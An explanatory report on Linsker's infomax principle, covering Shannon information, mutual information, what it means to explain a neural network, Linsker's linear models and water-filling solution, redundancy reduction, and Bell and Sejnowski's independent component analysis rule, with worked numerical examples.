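# The infomax principle and whether information theory explains what neural networks do

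## Measuring information, and what it would mean to explain a network

The infomax principle is Ralph Linsker's proposal, made in 1987 and 1988, that a layer of neurons, in a brain or a computer, should pass on as much information about its input as its noise and other constraints allow. "Information" here has the technical meaning Claude Shannon gave it in his 1948 theory of communication systems, such as telegraphs and telephones. Researchers have since used Shannon's measure to predict how sensory cells respond, to train artificial networks, and to describe what trained networks have learned. They disagree about how much such a description explains, partly because of disputes over mathematics and experiments, but also in good part because they want different things from an explanation.

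### Layers, weights and representations

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit or "neuron". To get a unit's number, the computer multiplies each number in the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products, and puts the total through a fixed curve. The first layer holds the input, say the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last holds the output, say the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Training sets the weights. It usually starts with random values, then adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

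Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, studied small networks that had to give a yes-or-no label to each input pattern. Each pattern was twelve binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible patterns. Up to seven layers followed the input, narrowing from 12 units to 2.

Machine-learning researchers call a layer's activity, treated as a function of the network's input, a *representation*. Philosophers usually reserve the word for a part of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and so to drive suitable behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suspect that researchers apply the word to any pattern of activity because they presume that the pattern has this function too. That presumption may well be right in a given case, but a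 measure of information requires only that the activity vary with the input.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, started from the idea that a message is a selection from a set of possible messages. The more uncertain the receiver is about which one will come, the more information its arrival provides. If the possible messages x have probabilities p(x), the *entropy* of the source is

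H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units of bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n bits, which is the most that n outcomes can have. The 4,096 input patterns above, all equally likely, come to 12 bits.

Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three requirements: it changes smoothly with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it gives the same total when one choice is broken into two successive choices. He put little weight on the proof and thought the real justification lay in what one can do with the definition. For example, entropy gives the length of the shortest adequate description, averaged over what a source produces. In one of Shannon's examples, a source emits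 the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, so its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. If an engineer writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, the message takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, and no code from which the receiver can recover the letters will do better.

Entropy measures only uncertainty. Shannon mentions a machine that computes the successive digits of π. The machine can produce only one sequence, so its entropy is zero no matter how much computation it does.

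*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Z), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. *Mutual information* is the difference that knowing Z makes:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Shannon called this quantity the rate of transmission, and Robert Fano later named it mutual information. It is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. It is also symmetric, so Z provides as much information about X as X does about Z.

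For a worked case, take a channel that carries one binary digit at a time and flips it 10% of the time, an example that MacKay (2003) uses to open a textbook on information theory. The sender tosses a fair coin to choose each digit, so H(X) is 1 bit. Suppose a 1 arrives. The receiver should now be 90% confident that the sender sent a 1, and the entropy of a 90/10 choice is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

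The sum is the same if a 0 arrives. So H(X|Z) is 0.469 bits, and each digit conveys 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The rate is below 0.9 bits per digit, even though nine digits in ten arrive intact, because the receiver doesn't know *which* digits are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a channel that carries 1,000 digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. Subtracting the errors would give 990 bits a second, but the actual rate is 919. At an error rate of 50%, half the digits would still arrive correct, but only by chance, and the receiver could do just as well by flipping a coin for each digit.

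The 0.531 is also this channel's *capacity*, the highest rate at which anyone can send data through it with as few errors as they like. MacKay imagines disk drives that corrupt one digit in ten. Storing the same data on about sixty of them and taking a majority vote would reduce the error rate to one in 10¹⁵. By Shannon's theorem, two drives are enough if they are big enough for the long code blocks that the theorem may require. Using two drives gives a rate of one half, which is below the capacity. Mutual information became important in engineering through results like this, in which a number computed from probabilities is a hard limit on what any device can do.

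Mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the channel. If the sender stops using the coin and always sends a 1, the same wire, with the same noise, conveys no information. Similarly, the mutual information between a trained network's input and its fifth layer can be very different depending on which photographs the experimenter feeds it and how often each kind appears. Because the quantity is an average over all those photographs, it doesn't describe what the network does with any one of them.

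### Two properties of mutual information

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby single out two properties as especially important for networks, and nearly every argument about information in networks uses one or both.

The *data processing inequality* applies when a signal passes through stages, X → Z → W, and each stage has access only to the one before. Then I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z), so W cannot hold more information about X than Z does, because W is produced from Z without further access to X. A network's layers fit this pattern if one treats each whole layer as a single variable. In Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, the twelve input digits carry about 0.99 bits about the correct label, and no later layer can carry more, regardless of training. A photograph file holds at least as much Shannon information about whether there is a cat in it as any layer computed from it. Some networks break the access condition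 with connections that carry a signal around a layer, so the skipped layer is no longer a complete stage in the chain.

The other property is *invariance under reversible re-coding*. If someone transforms Z in a way that can be exactly undone, I(X;Z) stays the same, because anyone with the transformed version can recover the original and so knows just as much about X. For example, if the noisy channel flipped every digit instead of one in ten, every digit would arrive wrong, but the channel would convey a full bit per digit because the receiver could flip them all back. Shannon had already proved a version of both properties for entropy. A device that transforms a stream of symbols never raises the stream's entropy, and leaves it unchanged if a second device could recover the input. This invariance is harmless for an engineer, but the main argument against information as an explanation of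 trained networks starts from it.

### Shannon's own cautions

Shannon set meaning aside on the first page of his 1948 paper, calling the "semantic aspects" of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telegraph doesn't know which message people will send, so the system has to work for every message they might select, and only the set of possible messages and their probabilities affect the design. Shannon's measure leaves out meaning by construction, so two messages with the same probability count the same, whatever they are about. He didn't say that information theory can have no bearing on meaning, though readers sometimes take his remark as proof of that.

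Within a few years people were applying the theory to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics, and in 1955 the chairman of the professional group for information theory at the Institute of Radio Engineers asked in an editorial whether the group ought to follow them. Shannon (1956) replied in *The Bandwagon*, a one-page warning that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He described its core as a deductive branch of mathematics whose main results were aimed in a specific direction, one not necessarily relevant to psychology or the social sciences. He thought many of its concepts would prove useful in other fields and that some results were already promising. But establishing an application was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain", and took slow work with hypotheses and experiments. If a human being sometimes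 behaves like an ideal decoder, he argued, that is an experimental fact, and researchers have to test it under a wide variety of conditions.

That seems the right standard for neural networks too. The data processing inequality is a theorem and needs no experiment, but it doesn't support the empirical claim that some layer, in an eye or a computer, maximises mutual information.

### Three things that "explain the network" can mean

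Someone who asks for an explanation of a trained network may want to know why it ended up with its weights, how it turns a particular input into a particular output, or what would happen if someone changed one of its parts. Even a very good answer to one of these questions can be of little help with the others.

To explain where a network's weights come from, we can look at how it was trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand this code, but hardly anyone understands the resulting weights in the same way, even though a researcher can print out every weight and compute anything about the network's activity. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through the rules by which they develop and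 learn, and they conjecture that brains may be similar. They leave open the possibility that someone will find a compact description of how trained networks work. They have a fair point about what is easiest to understand, but the same code, run on different data, would have produced a network that labels a particular cat correctly, so the code doesn't help much to explain why this network labelled it as a dog.

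Philosophers of science distinguish between *etiological* explanations, which give a thing's causal history, and *constitutive* explanations, which give the inner workings that underlie it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces this distinction to Wesley Salmon. For example, we can explain why a balloon expanded by saying that somebody heated it (etiological), or that the gas molecules inside moved faster and struck the rubber with greater force (constitutive). We can use the gas law, which relates temperature to volume, to predict that heated balloons always expand, but it doesn't describe what happens inside them.

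A *mechanistic explanation* is constitutive, meaning that it accounts for a behaviour by the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how they are organised. For a network, it describes step by step how the input becomes the output, using only things the network really contains. Williams and colleagues stress that mechanisms nest inside one another and that no single level is *the* mechanistic level, so the parts need not be single weights or units. But the explanation must include some of the causal structure between input and output. A model that gives only the inputs and outputs redescribes the behaviour without explaining it in this sense, much like saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power.

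*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation of a network should account for how it generalises to inputs that were not in its training data. The explanation consists of the computations, over learned representations, that lead from input to output. The paper also defines structure as compressibility, so a system has structure if the process behind its data can be described in fewer bits than the data themselves. But these bits measure the length of that description, and a short description of the process could be a mechanism.

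Finding out what changing a part would do requires an *intervention*, which means setting an internal variable of the network to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. The idea comes from general work on causation. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. The intervention must be "surgical", the term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, so that any effect runs through the variable that the experimenter changed. A drug trial without a placebo fails this test because patients may recover from being given a pill rather than from the drug in it. Networks are unusually easy to intervene on because a researcher can set a unit to zero (*ablation*), replace its activity with activity recorded on some other input (*patching*), or push a layer's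 activity in a chosen direction (*steering*), and then rerun the calculation with every weight unchanged.

A good mechanistic explanation should also predict the results of interventions, and Williams and colleagues consider this one of its main virtues. But people can predict the result of an intervention without having a mechanistic explanation. Doctors could know that smoking causes lung cancer, and that quitting lowers the risk, without knowing the steps in between. Likewise, a researcher may find that silencing one unit ruins a network's ability to recognise cats and still not know what the unit contributes.

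Anyone who has the joint probabilities of two variables can compute their mutual information without knowing how the network got its weights, what steps it takes, or what would happen if they were changed. Mutual information might still be evidence about any of these three questions, or even part of the answer. The rest of this report examines which of them an information measure can answer.

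## What the infomax principle claims

### A puzzle about Hebbian learning

Linsker, a researcher at IBM, arrived at the infomax principle while trying to understand his 1986 simulations. They used a version of *Hebb's rule*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that tend to be active together. The model had several layers, and each cell took inputs from a neighbourhood of cells in the previous layer. The first layer produced only random activity. But cells with overlapping neighbourhoods share inputs, so the activity of nearby cells in later layers was correlated, and Hebb's rule acted on those correlations.

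The network developed *centre-surround* cells, which respond to the contrast between a small patch and the ring around it, and then, in later layers, *orientation-selective* cells, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Biologists had found both kinds, in the same order, along the visual pathway of macaque monkeys. Linsker (1990) points out in *Perceptual Neural Organization* that macaques have orientation-selective cells at birth, so a model that needs no visual experience was of some interest.

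The kind of cell a layer developed depended on how wide a neighbourhood each cell drew on and how much correlation it took to strengthen a connection. MacKay and Miller independently studied the mathematics of the rule in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian Rules*. According to *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, they showed that cells in the third layer could become either centre-surround or two-lobed, depending on constants in the rule.

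Hebb's rule explains step by step how these connections grew, but in his 1987 paper *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, Linsker also asked "Why does this happen?" He wanted to know whether the rule causes a developing network to optimise some property that matters for processing information.

### From variance to information

Linsker's later review compares a cell under a Hebb-like rule to a committee whose recommendation is the average of its members' opinions, weighted by their voting strength. Members gain voting strength if they consistently agree with the recommendation and lose it if they consistently disagree. When voting strengths are random, the opinions mostly cancel and the recommendation is rarely strong. After many votes, the powerful members tend to agree with one another, so the committee is often strongly for or against.

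For a cell, this means its output comes to vary more from one input to the next. If there is a limit on the weights, such as a cap on the sum of their squares, a suitable Hebb-like rule finds the weighted sum of inputs with the largest possible variance. Statisticians call that sum the first *principal component* of the data.

Variance and information are closely related in the simplest case. Suppose that the inputs have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, that V is the variance of the cell's weighted sum, and that Gaussian noise of variance B then joins the output. The output conveys

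I = ½ ln(1 + V/B)

nats about the input. With V = 3 and B = 1 this is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. Since B doesn't change, the cell with the most variable output also conveys the most information. The two goals come apart when the noise depends on the weights. If one input line were very noisy, a larger weight on it would make the output vary more and could still make it less informative. Linsker took information to be the more general goal, and he proposed it for a whole layer instead of a single cell.

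Applying the principle to a whole layer differs from applying it to each cell separately, because cells that each maximise their own variance will all compute the same principal component. Take two uncorrelated input components with variances 4 and 1, and two cells that each have a total squared weight of 1. With noise of variance 1, the cells jointly convey 1.10 nats if both encode the stronger component and 1.15 if each encodes a different one. With noise of variance 4, encoding the stronger component twice is better, conveying 0.55 nats rather than 0.46, because the second copy helps to average out the noise. A layer that maximises joint information will therefore have varied cells when noise is low and more redundant ones when noise is high.

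### The principle stated exactly

The formal version comes from 1988, when Linsker, in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, wrote it for a layer that feeds the next layer, with no feedback. Write X for the activity of the first layer and Z for the activity of the second. Anyone who applies the principle has to supply two things:

- the probability distribution of the inputs, p(x), which the environment or an earlier layer determines;
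- a set S of allowed mappings from X to Z, where each mapping f consists of the conditional probabilities p(z|x), so that it includes the noise.

The principle is to choose the mapping in S for which

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ p(z|x) log [p(z|x)/p(z)] dz dx

is largest. Here p(z) is the overall probability of the output z, averaged over inputs. Linsker calls R the Shannon information rate, and it is the same quantity as the mutual information I(X;Z).

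Most of the biological assumptions are in the choice of the set S, which can limit the kind of function each cell computes (such as a weighted sum), how far connections reach, and how reliably cells transmit signals. The principle itself doesn't specify any of these.

Infomax takes the distribution of inputs from the environment and varies the mapping to maximise R. Finding a channel's capacity instead means holding the channel fixed and varying the distribution of inputs. Infomax also doesn't require any later stage to reconstruct the input. Earlier proposals that treated perception as data compression left open how to measure the quality of a reconstruction that the brain may never carry out. Linsker's formulation doesn't need such a measure. It treats two inputs as similar to the extent that noise makes it impossible to tell reliably from the layer's output which one was present.

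Because mutual information is symmetric, R is also the entropy of the output minus the entropy that noise alone puts there:

R = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Suppose a layer has eight possible outputs and uses them equally often, so H(Z) is 3 bits. If noise means each input can produce either of two outputs with equal probability, H(Z|X) is 1 bit, and R, the difference, is 2 bits. A good mapping therefore uses all its outputs about equally often and sends each input to as few outputs as it can. These aims can conflict, since spreading inputs over more output states may make neighbouring states easier to confuse.

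If there were no noise and the second layer could represent every input distinctly, copying the input would be optimal, and so would any reversible transformation of it. The principle makes specific predictions only when noise or some other limit prevents the layer from passing on all the information.

### The geometric model

Linsker illustrated the principle with a model in which each input is a point in a flat region of area A. Noise moves the point by a small distance, up to ν, and the mapping then assigns it to one of several discrete outputs. Choosing a mapping therefore means dividing the region into territories, one for each output M, with area A(M) and border length s(M).

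When all inputs are equally likely and the noise is small,

R ≈ −Σ [A(M)/A] log [A(M)/A] − (γν/A) Σ s(M),

where γ is a positive number that depends on the details of the noise. The first sum is the entropy of the output, which is largest when all territories have the same area. The second is the information lost to noise. Only inputs near a border can end up in the wrong territory, so the loss grows with the total length of the borders.

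For example, if we cut a square with sides of length 1 into four equal strips or four equal smaller squares, the output entropy is 2 bits either way. The internal borders have a total length of 3 for the strips and 2 for the squares, so the squares lose two-thirds as much information to noise. In general, the best territories are equal in area and compact.

If some inputs are more frequent than others, the territories should have equal probability instead of equal area. If half of all inputs fall within a tenth of the region, about half of the outputs should go to that tenth, so that common inputs are distinguished more finely than rare ones. Sensory maps in the brain have similar-looking distortions, with large areas of cortex for some parts of the body or the visual field, but the model alone doesn't establish that frequency is the reason.

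Linsker also applied the model to a simplified version of the orientation puzzle. Each input is a bar that varies in angle and in position along a line, and noise obscures any other difference between bars. The outputs form a single row, and interactions between neighbouring cells blur each output over a stretch of that row. If the blur is wide, the best mapping encodes position and ignores angle. If the blur is narrower, the best mapping also encodes angle, and the row divides into repeating intervals in which the cells in each part respond most strongly to a particular angle. This arrangement resembles the orientation columns of the visual cortex.

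This is a partial derivation, because Linsker assumed that the outputs are evenly spaced along a helix that winds through the space of positions and angles. That assumption already guarantees equal areas and an orderly map, so the principle determines only how steeply the helix winds. The example does show that infomax selects the attributes of the input that vary most relative to the noise, whether or not they are useful to the animal.

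### The linear Gaussian solution

The 1988 paper solves the problem exactly for a layer of linear cells with Gaussian inputs. Each output is a weighted sum plus independent noise of variance B:

z_n = Σ_i C_ni x_i + ν_n,

where C_ni is the weight from input i to output n. Let Q be the *covariance matrix* of the outputs, a table of how much each output varies and how far each pair varies together. A Gaussian distribution over N outputs has entropy ½ ln[(2πe)^N det Q], where det Q, the determinant, is proportional to the square of the volume that the cloud of outputs fills. For someone who knows the input, only the noise remains uncertain, and its entropy is ½ ln[(2πe)^N B^N]. Subtracting the second from the first gives

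R = ½ ln det(Q/B).

So the information depends on how widely the outputs are spread compared with the noise. Larger weights always increase it, so it has no maximum unless the weights are limited. Linsker therefore required the squares of each cell's weights to sum to 1.

He then arranged the cells in a ring, gave every cell the same pattern of weights relative to its own position, and let the correlation between two inputs depend only on the distance between them. Under these conditions one can split the input into waves of different spatial frequency, from broad undulations to fine detail, which are uncorrelated with each other. If λ_k is the variance of the kth wave in the input and g_k is the squared gain that the layer applies to it, the determinant becomes a product and the information becomes a sum:

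R = ½ Σ_k ln(1 + λ_k g_k/B), with Σ_k g_k = N.

The task is now to divide a fixed budget of gain among the components. A little more gain on component k increases R at the rate ½ / (B/λ_k + g_k). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every component that gets any gain, since otherwise moving some gain from one to another would help. So B/λ_k + g_k must equal some common level w, which gives

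g_k = w − B/λ_k, or zero if that is negative.

Engineers call this *water-filling*, because the gains match the depths of water poured into a vessel whose floor has height B/λ_k at position k. The amount of water equals the budget, and it settles at level w. Where the floor is higher than w, there is no water and the gain is zero.

Suppose three uncorrelated components have variances 4, 1 and 0.25, the noise has variance 1, and the total squared gain is 3. The floor heights are then 0.25, 1 and 4. If only the first two components are under water, 2w − 1.25 = 3, so the water level w is 2.125. The third floor is above this level, so the assumption holds.

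| Input variance | Floor height | Optimal squared gain | Information at optimum (nats) | Information with equal gains (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 1.070 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.377 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.112 |
| Total | | 3 | 1.447 | 1.263 |

The optimal layer discards the weakest component, but this depends on the noise as well as the input. If the noise variance falls to 0.1, the best gains are 1.15, 1.075 and 0.775, which is close to an equal split. If the variance rises above 4, the whole budget goes to the strongest component.

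Linsker's example had 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and inputs up to about six cells apart were strongly correlated. In the optimal solution, the 13 lowest frequencies had gains between 3.4 and 5.4 and the other 51 had zero gain, so the layer passed on the broad pattern and dropped the fine detail.

### The optimum does not fix the weights

Water-filling determines how much gain each frequency gets, but the weights also depend on the *phase* of each frequency, meaning where the peaks of its wave fall. R doesn't contain the phases, so they are arbitrary. *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion* (Linsker, 1992) gives an example with 64 cells. With all phases set to zero, each cell responds to a small patch of the input. With random phases and the same gains, the layer conveys exactly the same information, but each cell's weights form an irregular pattern across the whole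 input.

The freedom to choose the phases is part of a more general freedom to rotate the outputs, so that each new output is a mixture of the old ones. Rotation is reversible, so R stays the same. The total squared gain doesn't change either, and noise that is independent and of equal variance across the outputs remains so.

In the three-component case, one optimal layer has a unit with weight 1.369 on the first component and another with weight 1.061 on the second. Rotating these two outputs by 45 degrees gives a layer in which both units have weight 0.968 on the first component, with weights of 0.75 and −0.75 on the second. Both layers convey 1.447 nats, so the principle can't explain why a network has one arrangement and not the other. Yet a researcher recording from single units would find that each unit responds to one component in the first layer and to both in the second.

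Later work on related problems also found more than one optimal solution. Campa and colleagues (1995), in *Maximization of Mutual Information in a Linear Noisy Network*, dropped the assumption that input statistics are the same everywhere and derived a family of optimal weights. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes a space of equally good solutions for an encoder that compresses one signal while keeping information about another.

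### How noise and constraints shape the prediction

Linsker was trying to predict the weights of biological cells, so he treated the arbitrary phases as a defect of this first model, which he called Model A. He also described its limit on squared weights as "quite arbitrary" and not biologically natural. He changed the noise to deal with both problems.

In Model B, noise enters separately on every input line. Making all the weights larger gains nothing because it amplifies the noise along with the signal, and the solution is the same as before even without an explicit limit on the weights.

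In Model C, Linsker made long connections noisier than short ones because the branches of real neurons tend to stay within a small region. A cell now loses information by drawing on distant inputs, so solutions that spread across the whole input are no longer as good as compact ones. Linsker ran a numerical search with 32 cells from several random starting points, and it usually found the same pattern of weights, apart from an overall factor. The pattern is centre-surround, with a positive peak in the centre and shallow negative regions on either side. Reversing the signs of all the weights gives a pattern that conveys the same amount of information.

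Model D adds a limit on the output, since a real neuron can't fire faster than some maximum rate. A gain control scales each cell's output to a variance of 1 before more noise enters, so the cell has only a limited number of distinguishable output levels. This limit makes the negative surround deeper. Nearby inputs are correlated, and much of their variation comes from the whole area getting brighter or darker together. A cell that subtracts its surroundings uses less of its limited range on this shared variation and has more left for local differences. For a signal that changes over time, the same model gives a cell that responds positively to recent input and negatively to somewhat older input, so it is sensitive to change.

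Linsker more or less built the locality of the centre-surround cells into Model C, because he chose the noise to penalise distance. The negative surround is a better prediction, since he assumed nothing about inhibition, but it also varies with the noise. It became shallower when he increased the noise on the input lines, and with very high output noise it became shallower and moved outwards.

The choice of constraint can reverse a prediction. Bialek (2024), in *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life*, solves nearly the same linear problem but limits the total variance of the outputs instead of the total squared weight. The optimum is then to give every component the same output variance, which engineers call *whitening*. For the three components above, with a total output signal variance of 6, each should have an output variance of 2, so the squared gains are 0.5, 2 and 8. The weakest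 component, which got nothing under the limit on weights, now gets the most gain, although the inputs and noise are the same and both calculations maximise mutual information.

Either constraint can be appropriate. A limit on output variance is a reasonable way to represent a limited firing rate, and a limit on weights could represent the resources needed to build connections. (When the inputs are noisy, amplifying very weak components stops being worthwhile, which limits whitening too.) But a successful prediction supports the principle only in combination with a particular noise model and constraint, and it is much weaker evidence if the researcher chose those after seeing the data. Ideally, researchers would measure the noise and the limits independently, then check whether the cells match the prediction.

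In 1992, Linsker found another way to settle the phases, by making the cells slightly nonlinear. He added a small term proportional to the cube of each cell's response, which strengthens large signals relative to the noise. This favours cells that are nearly silent for most inputs and respond strongly to a few. When the inputs consisted of localised bumps, the compact cells now conveyed more information than the scrambled ones, according to a version of the information measure that treats the outputs as Gaussian. The cubic term also settled how to divide the gain when each location has several types of cell, another question the linear theory leaves open. When the input patterns occurred at many sizes, the best arrangement had cell types that specialised in different scales. The method needs inputs with structure beyond pairwise correlations, which purely Gaussian inputs lack.

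### A local learning rule

R depends on the joint behaviour of every input and output, but a single connection in a brain receives only a few of those signals. So it was unclear whether a network of simple cells could maximise R. In 1992 Linsker published a rule that maximises it for linear networks with Gaussian signals. The rule uses only *local* information, meaning signals available at the connection or cell that changes.

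The rule alternates between two phases. In the learning phase, the network receives examples of signal plus noise, and the forward connections change by a Hebbian rule, so they strengthen when input and output are active together. In the unlearning phase, the network receives noise alone, and the same connections change by the opposite, anti-Hebbian rule. The phases correspond to the two terms of R, because the learning phase raises the total entropy of the output and the unlearning phase lowers the part that comes from noise. Connections between the output cells make each cell's changes depend on what the other cells already convey. Each of these connections has a separate strength for each phase, and both strengths change by an anti-Hebbian rule. Each step uses one example, but the average step is in the direction that increases the information fastest.

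This partly answers the question Linsker started with. Hebbian changes appear in the rule because they are part of what increases mutual information. He had found something similar for networks that form orderly maps. The learning rule he derived directly from the information measure in *How to Generate Ordered Maps by Maximizing the Mutual Information* contains Hebb-like changes along with cooperation and competition between cells. His 1987 paper had already suggested that the principle might explain what such an algorithm is "for", and that the algorithm would show that simple cells can come close to the optimum. In 1990, Linsker cautioned that the existence of local algorithms doesn't establish that "nature in fact makes use of the principle".

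The two-phase rule covers only linear cells and Gaussian signals. Linsker later gave a local rule that also works for nonlinear output cells and any input distribution (*A Local Learning Rule That Enables Information Maximization for Arbitrary Input Distributions*, 1997).

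## How infomax differs from redundancy reduction and independent component analysis

Researchers applied information theory to the senses long before Linsker. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness and most edges continue, so someone who knows part of an image can guess much of the rest. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave proposed that a major function of perception is to "strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation" and describe the input more concisely. He connected this with detecting edges and corners, where guesses based on the surroundings tend to fail.

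The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in papers from 1959 and 1961 that neurons reduce redundancy. As Linsker describes it, Barlow's model has discrete signals and no noise, so a layer can remove the correlations between its inputs and the original can still be recovered exactly. The reason for removing them could be a limit on the average firing rate in later stages, which Barlow called "economy of impulses".

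Suppose two input cells are each active half the time and agree 90% of the time. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, but once we know the first, only 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain about the second, so together they carry 1.469 bits. The *redundancy* is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, here 0.531 bits. Let one output cell copy the first input, and let the other fire only when the two inputs disagree. The outputs are independent, so the redundancy is zero, and the average number of active cells falls from 1 to 0.6. No information is lost, because the inputs can be worked out from the outputs.

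Under infomax, the economical code is no better than the original, since both convey 1.469 bits. If the first cell sometimes fails, the original code is safer, because the second cell still lets us guess the first correctly 90% of the time, whereas in the economical code the second cell carries no information about the first.

### When noise makes redundancy useful

The same conflict is why, in Linsker's linear model, cells should differ when noise is low and duplicate each other when it is high. To see where the change comes, take two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, such as the brightness of two neighbouring points. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Two output cells, each with squared weights that total 1 and independent noise of variance B, could carry one component each. This diverse code conveys

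½ log₂(1 + 1.6/B) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.4/B) bits.

Alternatively, both cells could carry the stronger component. Averaging the two copies halves the noise, so this redundant code conveys ½ log₂(1 + 3.2/B) bits.

| Noise variance | Diverse code (bits) | Redundant code (bits) | Best code with these weight limits (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 3.21 |
| 0.53 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

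The two codes perform equally well at a noise variance of about 0.53, but neither is optimal. If the weights are free to vary, the optimum shifts gradually as noise increases. In one optimal arrangement at 0.53, each cell gives one of the original inputs a weight of 0.97 and the other a weight of 0.26. Both cells should carry the same component only above a variance of about 1.07.

Linsker called this the "redundancy-diversity" tradeoff. In his Model C, where long connections were noisier, the cells' receptive fields broadened and overlapped more as he raised the noise. Because nearby cells in the brain often respond alike, he thought a theory of sensory coding had to explain why redundancy is sometimes added as well as removed.

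However, low noise alone doesn't make the two principles agree. At a noise variance of 0.1, two cells that simply copy the original inputs convey 3.20 bits, the same as the diverse code, because one code is a rotation of the other. Yet the copied signals have a correlation of 0.6 and a redundancy of 0.32 bits. To get Barlow's code from infomax, we need a different limit, on the variance of each cell's output. If that variance must be 1, copying still conveys 3.20 bits, but carrying the two uncorrelated components, rescaled to that variance, conveys 3.46.

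Jean-Pierre Nadal and Néstor Parga proved a general version in 1994. They let the network adapt both its weights and the curve that turns each cell's weighted sum into an output. With bounded, invertible curves, no input noise and vanishingly small output noise, maximising information leads to a *factorial code*, in which the outputs are statistically independent. To see why, write the information as

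I(X;Z) = Σ H(Z_i) − redundancy − noise entropy.

The noise entropy doesn't depend on the mapping. Each cell can reach its maximum entropy by adjusting its curve so that it uses every part of its range equally often. Reversibly reshaping one cell's output doesn't change the redundancy, so the weights should minimize the redundancy. Nadal and Parga extended the result to linear cells under a suitable constraint on each cell, like the limit on variance above. The result also holds, to a first approximation, when the input noise is small compared with the output noise and the output noise is independent across cells.

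### Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and it can help separate mixed signals. Suppose two people are talking and two microphones each record a different mixture of their voices. If the first recording is s₁ + 0.5s₂ and the second is 0.5s₁ + s₂, subtracting half the second from the first leaves 0.75s₁, which is the first voice alone. Someone who doesn't know the mixing proportions has to work out what to subtract using only the recordings. *Independent component analysis*, or ICA, does this by looking for weighted sums of the recordings that are as statistically independent as possible, assuming the original sources were independent.

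Bell and Sejnowski (1994), in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, derived a method for this from infomax, and published a fuller account as *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995). Their network has as many outputs as inputs. It computes u = Wx, where W is an invertible matrix of weights, and then puts each sum through the logistic curve

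y_i = g(u_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−u_i)),

which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

The derivation takes the limit of zero noise. For continuous signals, mutual information grows without bound as the noise vanishes, but the part that depends on the weights is just the output entropy H(Y), so that is what the network should maximise. Let J be the determinant of the *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes with each input. Its absolute value is the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. Stretching a volume dilutes the probability in it, so p(y) = p(x)/|J|. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

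H(Y) = H(X) + E[ln |J|],

where E denotes the average over inputs. The input entropy H(X) doesn't depend on the weights, which leaves

ln |J| = ln |det W| + Σ ln g′(u_i).

The first term grows with the size of the weights and falls towards minus infinity as two units approach computing the same thing. The second term falls if the weights are so large that the units mostly operate on the flat ends of the curve, where different inputs produce almost the same output.

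The slope of the logistic curve is y(1 − y). Differentiating with respect to W therefore gives the update

ΔW ∝ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The second term is anti-Hebbian, since it weakens a connection when a positive input coincides with an output above one half. The first keeps the units different from one another. It requires the inverse of the whole weight matrix, so, unlike Linsker's rules, the update isn't local to a connection or cell.

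Learning stops when the average update is zero. If we multiply that condition by Wᵀ, it says that for any two different units i and j,

E[(2y_i − 1)u_j] = 0.

The nonlinear infomax rule requires each unit's weighted sum to be uncorrelated with a nonlinear function of every other unit's sum. Ordinary decorrelation imposes one condition on each pair of units, which many different mixtures can satisfy. This rule imposes two, because the function can be applied to either unit's sum, and independent sources satisfy both if their distributions are symmetric about zero. The nonlinearity makes the rule sensitive to statistics beyond variances and correlations, which is why it can separate sources when a linear infomax network can't.

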